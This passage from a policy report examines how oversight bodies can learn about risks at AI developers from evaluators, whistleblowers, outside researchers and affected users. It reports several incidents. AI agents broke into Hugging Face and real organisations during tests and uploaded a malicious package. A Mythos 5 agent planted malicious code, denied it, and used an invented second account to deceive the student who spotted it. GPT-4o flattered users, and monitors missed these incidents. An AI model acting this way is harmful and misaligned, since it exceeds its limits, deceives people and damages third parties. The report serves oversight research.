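| Several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints | METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks | Four organisations |
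| Open methods and findings, with brief redaction limited to critical interests | In November, Anthropic could remove anything non-public | Transluce faces a similarly broad right and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR has its own funding but depends on Anthropic for access | Short pilots, with later access still under negotiation |
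| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff, and candid private talks with employees | Promised | Not provided |

Both companies come closest to meeting the condition about using several organisations. That helps less with clientitis than it seems to, because evaluators who belong to the same community and see records chosen by the same developer may make the same mistakes. The condition on employees would help more, because evaluators could learn things the developer had not chosen to show them by talking privately with employees, without management arranging it. The letter would let developers redact material to protect intellectual property, security, privacy and public safety. Anthropic could probably have justified many of its November redactions on those grounds, but it would have had to make the case for each one.

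Charnock and colleagues ask for several things that the letter does not. Developers would have to give evaluators any information they requested or give a specific reason for refusing. Transluce can publish OpenAI's refusals, but its terms do not require OpenAI to explain them. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to run continuously, which Anthropic has promised and OpenAI has not.

They would also require the developer to respond. A named senior employee would answer for how the company handled the findings, and the company would publish a plan listing the recommendations it accepted, then report on its progress. An evaluator that knows its criticism will get a public answer has less need to win the developer over in private, so it should be less tempted to soften that criticism. Transluce's published terms contain no such requirement.

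Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious concerns first to the developer's board or a similar body, and to a government body if nothing else works. Transluce's agreement provides the first step, through the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee sided with management over a dangerous internal model, Transluce could say publicly that restrictions had affected its conclusions, but the published terms do not give it a way to tell a regulator what it had found.

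## Employees as a source

Under its published terms, Transluce has no way to tell a regulator about a dangerous internal model. The developer's employees sometimes can, because several laws protect people who report to a public authority. They also know things that the developer leaves out of the records it hands over.

### What employees know

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

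No test of the models could have revealed that conversation. Someone reading the monitoring logs might have found the gap, but would not have learned that executives knew about it and chose speed. An overseer needs to know this, because a company that overlooked a problem may only need better monitoring, while one that accepted the problem to meet a deadline may need a penalty. The gap probably mattered. In late October, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours in advance.

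Employees can also answer more ordinary questions, such as which records exist, what the teams call them, and whether anyone follows the written procedure. METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to discover that a word they took for a project phase was an agent's name. An employee who knew the term might have explained it in a minute.

But each employee sees only part of the company. Someone who knows that a monitor was off may not know that another team had a backup running, and some complaints are really disagreements about research priorities. An oversight body therefore needs to check an employee's report before treating it as a finding.

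### What keeps them quiet

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

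The following month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), they argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. VentureBeat reported that they wanted companies to adopt four principles protecting whistleblowers and critics. One was an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which could have been an evaluator such as METR.

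Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. The agreements they were protesting may explain why. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports a similar case from September 2026, in which a researcher left Anthropic because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. An overseer can learn from a general warning like this that an insider is worried, but not which logs to ask for.

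The 2024 signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. Testing a powerful model with weak monitoring may be dangerous without breaking any law. An employee who objects has no violation to report, and most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. If dismissed, a foreign researcher whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country.

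### What OpenAI's policy allows

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), adopted in January, lets staff report to an outside authority without telling the company first. It forbids retaliation and provides an anonymous reporting line. The company's compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts and can pass them to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading developer's. At the time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs. But AIWI also found that OpenAI's promise against retaliation was not clearly enforceable in court, and that employees could not appeal an outcome they disagreed with.

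OpenAI's policy does not protect an employee who goes to a private evaluator. It defines outside authorities as legislatures, government bodies that enforce laws, and other public bodies legally authorised to receive reports. The UK AI Security Institute does not enforce laws, so a report to it might not be protected either. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. In an accompanying notice, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

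Under the policy, OpenAI promises to protect an employee who tells California's attorney general that managers switched off a safety monitor. But it could treat telling METR the same thing over a private messaging app as two kinds of misconduct.

### Whom the law protects

| Law | Who | Which disclosures | To whom | A private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power to act | No |
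| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, national authorities, or EU bodies such as the AI Office | Only in the few cases where the directive protects public disclosure |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | No |

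SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The two employees who warned about monitoring at OpenAI might have struggled to show that they foresaw anything so large. The act's other ground is more useful to people in their position, because a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published safety framework. An employee who can point to a commitment in the framework that the developer broke does not have to predict a disaster.

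If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer with no responsibility for safety risks falls outside these rules, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not restrict who can use its anonymous channel. However, the policy omitted several of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report, though OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice.

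In Europe, the AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025, with a secure inbox where its staff can ask follow-up questions. The whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It is stronger than SB 53 in some respects, because it covers many more people and, if someone suffers a reprisal after reporting, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

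The directive's main weakness is that most of the people who build models at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. They can report to the AI Office, but if they were dismissed they would probably have to rely on American law, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients it covers. The AI Office has the strongest powers over developers, but contacting it is therefore risky for many of the best-informed employees. CAISI has far weaker powers, but as part of the Commerce Department it would presumably count as a federal authority under SB 53.

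The directive comes closest to protecting someone who talks to a private evaluator. According to OpenAI's appendix for EU staff, the law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society groups if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A non-profit evaluator might count as a civil society group, but an employee couldn't be sure that a court would agree.

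Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. Its most important change would be to protect employees who warn about serious dangers when no law has been broken. Congress had not passed the bill when AIWI published its assessment in January 2026. Even if it passes, employees who approach private evaluators will remain unprotected.

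A law that protected disclosures to any outsider would also protect leaks to competitors. Legislators could instead protect only disclosures to government-approved evaluators, such as the independent verifiers California plans to recognise under SB 813. Until they do, employees are safer going to a public authority, which can bring in an evaluator itself, as the European Commission already can. Employees can also speak to a lawyer first. US federal trade secrets law protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to a lawyer or government official in order to report a suspected breach of the law.

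### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on that investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

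The events that led OpenAI to fire three safety researchers seem to have started with a leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to the House Democrats' letter, the company found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with him.

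Greenblatt was also one of the three outsiders OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. So the company suspected its employees of leaking to someone it had recently wanted some of them to cooperate with.

OpenAI has said that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. The company had other reasons to worry about its secrets, since the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer only weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

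The researchers gave their version on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source of The Information's article and say they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also describe each case separately:

- **Korbak** says the head of safety told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way.
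- **Wang** says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
- **Balesni** was negotiating with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says senior leaders knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

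OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be partly true. The company may have objected to how he shared information with METR rather than to the contact itself. Its January policy had already listed using unapproved channels as misconduct, which supports OpenAI's position if the Signal chats concerned company business. But an employee whose managers asked him to work closely with outsiders could reasonably have assumed he had more freedom than usual. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing the messages and OpenAI's list of violations.

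The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the three said they were mostly doing work that OpenAI had approved. That might make it harder for them to use whistleblower law. If Korbak had gone to METR specifically to report a danger, SB 53 would not have covered the disclosure.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that people still at OpenAI were guessing what was allowed. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The three have an interest in making these claims, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the fear is plausible even if OpenAI was right about the violations, because an employee who does not know which conversations the company punishes may avoid all of them. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly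 how staff may work with outside organisations. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and wanted answers to their questions by 13 November.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. It did not, and it included METR in the programme it announced in November. Formal cooperation with evaluators has survived, but informal contact looks more dangerous than it did in the summer because OpenAI now approves which employees may talk freely to Apollo.

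Balesni's and Wang's careers also show how closely insiders and evaluators can be connected. An employee who used to work at Apollo or the UK institute knows whom to call there and may trust them. But an evaluator that relies only on former colleagues will mostly hear from people who already share its concerns.

### How useful are tips?

The longest record comes from finance. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays the person who sent it between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid $255 million to 47 people. Those awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, so 47 out of 25,000 is not a success rate. The figures do show that a programme can produce valuable cases even when most of the tips it receives are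 of little use.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

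The study could count only frauds that somebody discovered, and accounting fraud is illegal, unlike many dangerous practices in AI. But employees exposed more frauds than auditors did, even though auditors have legal access to company records. The difference in health care suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward, though that industry differs in other ways too. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules offers a reward. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on reports under SB 53, which should show how many AI employees use the law.

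AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This may mean that internal reporting is riskier, or only that most people complain to a manager first. Either way, an oversight body should expect that many employees who contact it have already raised the matter inside the company, so managers may be able to guess who they are.

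### Using a report without exposing its source

Suppose an employee wants to report that a developer switched off one of its monitors for a weekend, and that only five people knew. Before the employee makes contact, the oversight body should already have published a plain statement of which laws protect people who report to it and which do not. A private evaluator should state that the law probably will not protect someone who brings it confidential information, and should direct that person to a lawyer and to an authority to which reporting is legally protected. An employee who is unsure whether a concern is serious can use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which puts questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

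The body then needs a channel that lets it exchange messages with employees who stay anonymous, such as the AI Office's secure inbox. It should tell employees not to use work computers, work phones or the company's network. One or two staff should handle the original message and keep anything that identifies the source from the investigators. They should ask how the employee knows about the monitor, who else knows, and whether the employee has already complained to anyone. The answers help the body judge how reliable the report is and how easily the developer could trace it to the employee.

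The handlers should next rewrite the report in their own words and leave out details that only a few people could have known. They should never show the developer the original document. In 2017 the Intercept, a news site, showed the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to check that it was genuine. Creases on the pages suggested that someone had printed it. Investigators found that six people had printed it. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the Intercept from her work computer, and she went to prison.

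Investigators can now compare the report with evidence they already hold. They might look for a gap in earlier monitoring data, a similar complaint from someone else, or a claim in the developer's safety framework that the monitor runs continuously. The comparison may show, before anyone takes a risk, that the report is wrong. If the report still looks credible, investigators will usually need the developer's records.

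If the body asked for that monitor's logs from that weekend, the developer would immediately suspect the five people. The body should instead ask for a list of every interruption to every monitor over the past year. If the list contains 40 interruptions that 150 people knew about, the developer has far more possible sources to consider. The list would also show whether the weekend was an isolated case.

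Even a broad request can reveal that somebody has talked if the body makes such requests only after a tip. Suppose the body has a 10% chance of receiving a tip about a developer's monitoring in any quarter. If it asks for the records only then, every request reveals a tip. If it also asks in 30% of the quarters without a tip, the probability that a request followed a tip is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or about 27%. If it asks every quarter, the developer learns nothing from the request, and the probability stays at 10%. Routine requests to every developer therefore protect sources best, although they give the body more records to read.

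The EU AI Office has to state the purpose of a formal request and specify the information it wants. It could give a general purpose, such as checking whether monitoring works as the developer described. Evaluators without legal powers could include access to broad categories of records in their initial agreements with developers, before they have any source to protect.

If the records confirm the report, the body can base its findings on them and never mention the tip. If they show no interruption that weekend, the employee may have been mistaken or the list may be incomplete. The handlers can ask the employee through the anonymous channel what other records would show the shutdown, perhaps staff schedules or automatic alerts. The body can then add those records to its next routine request.

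An urgent danger may leave no time for this. At first contact, the body should explain when it might have to act in a way that exposes the source, so the employee can decide how much to tell. It should also stay in touch afterwards, because a developer can wait before retaliating. OpenAI's policy provides for checking on some employees 30 to 45 days after an internal investigation closes. An outside body could check then too, and again a year later.

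## Outside researchers and affected users as sources

A developer can dismiss an employee who reports a problem, but it has less power over people who do not work for it. Outside researchers study its products without an invitation, and users experience them every day. Both groups see much less than employees do. Looking at who first noticed each recent incident helps show how much an oversight body could learn from these groups.

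### Who noticed first?

| Incident | Who noticed first | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes flattering, April 2025 | Some of OpenAI's testers sensed something odd before release; users identified the problem afterwards | Why it had happened |
| Death of Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user, April 2025 | His parents | How many other users were in danger |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people, from December 2025 | People whose photos others had altered, and other users of X | How xAI had tested Grok |
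| Anthropic's models break into real systems during tests, from January 2026 | Anthropic, in one case seven months later | At first, that there was a fourth case |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Whose model was responsible |
| A UK government test reaches a real software project, July 2026 | Very probably a student | That he was arguing with an AI agent |

The GPT-4o update is the hardest case to classify because OpenAI's staff noticed a problem first, but the company acted only after the public had noticed too. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, and it made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard tests had looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers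 said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that people had begun to notice the excessive praise by the weekend, and Fortune (2025) describes users flooding social media with examples. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In July 2026 Hugging Face caught the break-in with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model powered it. OpenAI had missed several chances to stop its agents earlier. Its technical report says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network, and on-call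 staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, after a shared server failed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it on 26 June. It repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later it found evidence that its own agents were probably the attackers.

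Anthropic found its incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and within two days found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In one case a model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour.

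A fourth case, from January, came to light in August. Anthropic says its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found while assembling records for an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real.

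The last incident happened while an oversight body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with open internet access. An agent tried to slip malicious code into myNetwork, a program on GitHub. Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas looking for projects to strengthen his CV, spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent denied it, then used a second account, under the name of an invented German engineer, to vouch for itself. Demir began to doubt his judgement. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The project's creator rejected the code.

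AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. But Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from the institute's technical report that puts Demir's warning during the agent's 34.5-hour run. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alarm, and the agent had time to argue with Demir and bring in a second account, so he very probably noticed first. AISI was in a developer's position, and it too needed outsiders to catch what its monitoring had missed.

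Six incidents are too few to show how often each group is the first to notice a problem. They are also well-known cases rather than a random sample, and they leave out incidents that nobody noticed and dangers that evaluators caught before release, which never became incidents. No invited evaluator was the first to notice any incident in the table. But if evaluators were the first to notice a third of all such incidents, a random sample of six would still include none of those about 9% of the time.

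A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's incidents. But Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing. Holz's claim that nobody outside the labs could have discovered what had happened is also too strong. Hugging Face and Demir each discovered an attack, although they needed the people running the tests to tell them what was behind it.

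### What researchers can learn without an invitation

In 2023 a group of researchers, some of them from Google DeepMind, asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After a while it began to print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers needed an account, but no permission to run the test or publish the results. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing.

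The same study also shows the limits of testing a model through a user account. OpenAI had not revealed its training data, so the researchers could confirm that the model had memorised a passage only by finding the same text online, and they could not tell how much private material it had memorised that was not online. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, or see which warnings the developer's staff ignored. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators who can only send questions and read answers cannot rigorously test many properties that matter for safety, even with complete control over test design.

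Outsiders can measure much more when a model's output is public. Grok posted its images on X, so the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, could take a random sample of 20,000. The group estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Nobody outside OpenAI could make a similar estimate for ChatGPT, because its conversations are private.

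Companies can use their terms of service against this work at any time. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, but researchers have to try to bypass them in order to test them. Soon after the "poem" study appeared, ChatGPT began to warn people who made the same request that they might be breaking the rules. A company can also close a researcher's account, as Midjourney and Facebook have done, or sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its earlier research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had said, but a researcher working alone might have given in long before then.

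Developers' safety filters can obstruct honest investigators too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attackers' activity with leading commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because of the many real attack commands in them. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

### Safe harbours, flaw reports and rights to data

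In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they acted in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

The main objection is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. A company that sees someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon cannot know that person's intentions, and Hugging Face's experience shows that automatic filters are bad at telling researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent organisations such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that researchers could appeal after losing an account. Vetting would take the decision away from the developer, but it would also favour people with university jobs, and Demir, a student working on his own, would probably never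 have applied.

Developers and governments have adopted only parts of the idea. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, developers agree to give some independent evaluators free access after a model's release and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, if they follow certain rules. This protects evaluators a developer has accepted, but not people who never applied. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a study of whether a chatbot is biased or harms teenagers may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into AI's trustworthiness, reasoning that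 researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account closures, which copyright law could not fix.

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Software security has a well-established system for this. For example, OpenAI reported the weaknesses its agents had exploited to JFrog, which makes the server software, and one weakness received a public identification number. JFrog's other customers could then look up the number and check whether they had the same weakness. No equally established system exists for flaws in how a model behaves, even though a trick that works on one company's chatbot often works on others.

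In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a shared centre for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would fill in a standard form describing the flaw and how to reproduce it, and the centre would pass the report to every developer whose models might be affected. An oversight body with access to the centre could see which flaws several people had reported and how long each developer had taken to respond. At present, a developer that receives a report through its own channel may be the only party that knows about it.

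The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers studying serious risks to society, such as harm to children, have been able to apply to a national regulator for data that a platform does not publish. The regulator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. It then sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

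The act also entitles researchers to collect data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing such research.

The act does not cover AI models as such. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it or if a designated platform builds it in, as X did with Grok. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. Even for a designated chatbot, the act would mostly help researchers study how people use it, and would help little with unreleased models. But the procedure is worth copying, because a researcher whose request comes from a regulator does not need to stay on good terms with the company.

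### One family's complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it at length about suicide. He took his own life in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found the conversations. In August they sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in them. In their complaint, they also say that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

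OpenAI acknowledged on the day they sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An evaluator who tested ChatGPT with single questions would have missed this weakness. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Later that month OpenAI introduced parental controls.

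In October OpenAI published an estimate that no outsider could have made: in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people.

The Raines were one of several reasons for the FTC's order. Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families had also sued. Journalists had obtained Meta's internal rules on how its chatbots could talk to children. After Garcia sued, the FTC took almost eleven months to act.

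Complaints, incident databases, lawsuits and regulators' inquiries provide different kinds of evidence about harm. A complaint gives an official one detailed case, and incident databases help people find similar cases. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions and human editors, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, though a settlement may keep them from the public. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. A regulator can ask several companies the same questions and compare their answers.

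Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting harm after a model's release, like those for medicines, and noted that existing regulators might be able to act on the reports without new powers over AI. California adopted a narrow version in SB 53, which requires the state's emergency services office to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public as well as developers. The definition covers catastrophic harms and some losses of control over a model, so a family like the Raines would probably have to complain elsewhere. In the EU, companies that build on a general-purpose model can lodge a formal complaint with the AI Office, while members of the public have to go to national authorities.

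### Why complaints are hard to interpret

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a problem is. By August 2025 the FTC had received about 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, according to records Wired obtained, and at least seven described delusions or other severe psychological crises. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, but seven complaints could not have indicated a number of that size.

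Reporting is also uneven. In the ten months to May 2022, carmakers told the US road safety regulator about 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them involved Teslas. But Tesla had far more cars with such systems on the road than most of its rivals, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, so it was impossible to tell from these figures whether its system was more dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer that makes it easy to report problems could look worse than one that ignores its users, because more of its problems would be reported.

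Databases can add mistakes. On the day Reuters published Demir's story, the OECD's monitor created the entry *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that wrongly named a British government lab as the AI's developer. The lab was testing the AI, which Anthropic had developed. Anyone using the entry to compare developers would have blamed the wrong organisation.

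The hardest problem with users' complaints is establishing whether the product caused the harm. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing in court that he had shown signs of risk long before and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Some of them would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT, so a few tragic cases cannot prove that it raises the risk. But complaints could not rule out a serious effect either. If ChatGPT increased the rate by 1%, it would cause about 700 extra deaths a year, which could not be distinguished from the rest.

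Organised campaigns can further distort public input. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and one student on the other side of the debate produced more than 7 million.

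Sincere campaigns can mislead too, because people may not complain about a harm they enjoy. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and so many people protested that it quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Some had become attached to the model that other users had mocked for its flattery in April. OpenAI thinks the model had become more flattering partly because it was trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

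### Using outside reports to question developers

These faults make outside reports poor evidence of how often something happens, or why. They are much more useful for deciding what an oversight body should ask for. In three of the incidents, an outside report pointed to something the developer already knew or could find in its own records.

| Outside report | Question for the developer | What the developer had |
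|---|---|---|
| Users notice that ChatGPT has become flattering | What did staff say when they tried the update by hand? | Testers' comments that it felt slightly off |
| A family finds months of conversations about suicide | Do safeguards weaken as conversations get longer? | Knowledge that they could |
| Hugging Face reports an attack by an unknown AI agent | Do your records contain any of these stolen passwords? | Files containing passwords that Hugging Face had already cancelled |

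An inspector who had asked OpenAI only for its GPT-4o test results would have seen good results. Users' complaints about flattery would have given the inspector a reason to ask which tests measured it, and OpenAI would have had to reply that none did.

The Hugging Face case shows most clearly why both kinds of evidence matter. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had taken, and OpenAI held records of what its agents had done. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it sent Hugging Face the passwords it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. An oversight body could make such comparisons routinely by collecting technical details from the victim of any attack by AI agents and asking every developer to search its logs for them. If one had done this on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner.

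After an incident at one developer, an oversight body could also ask every other developer to check for similar ones and report what its search covered, including which records it left out. Anthropic searched voluntarily and found three break-ins within two days of starting, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed since April.

The developer's records can also supply the figures that complaints lack. After the Raines' lawsuit, for example, a body could have asked the developer how many teenagers had long conversations about suicide, how often the safeguards failed in those conversations, and whether failures became more common after particular updates. Comparing a product with its earlier versions avoids some of the problems of comparing counts across companies, whose users and reporting systems differ. The body would still have to allow for publicity, because a well-known lawsuit prompts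 more people to complain.

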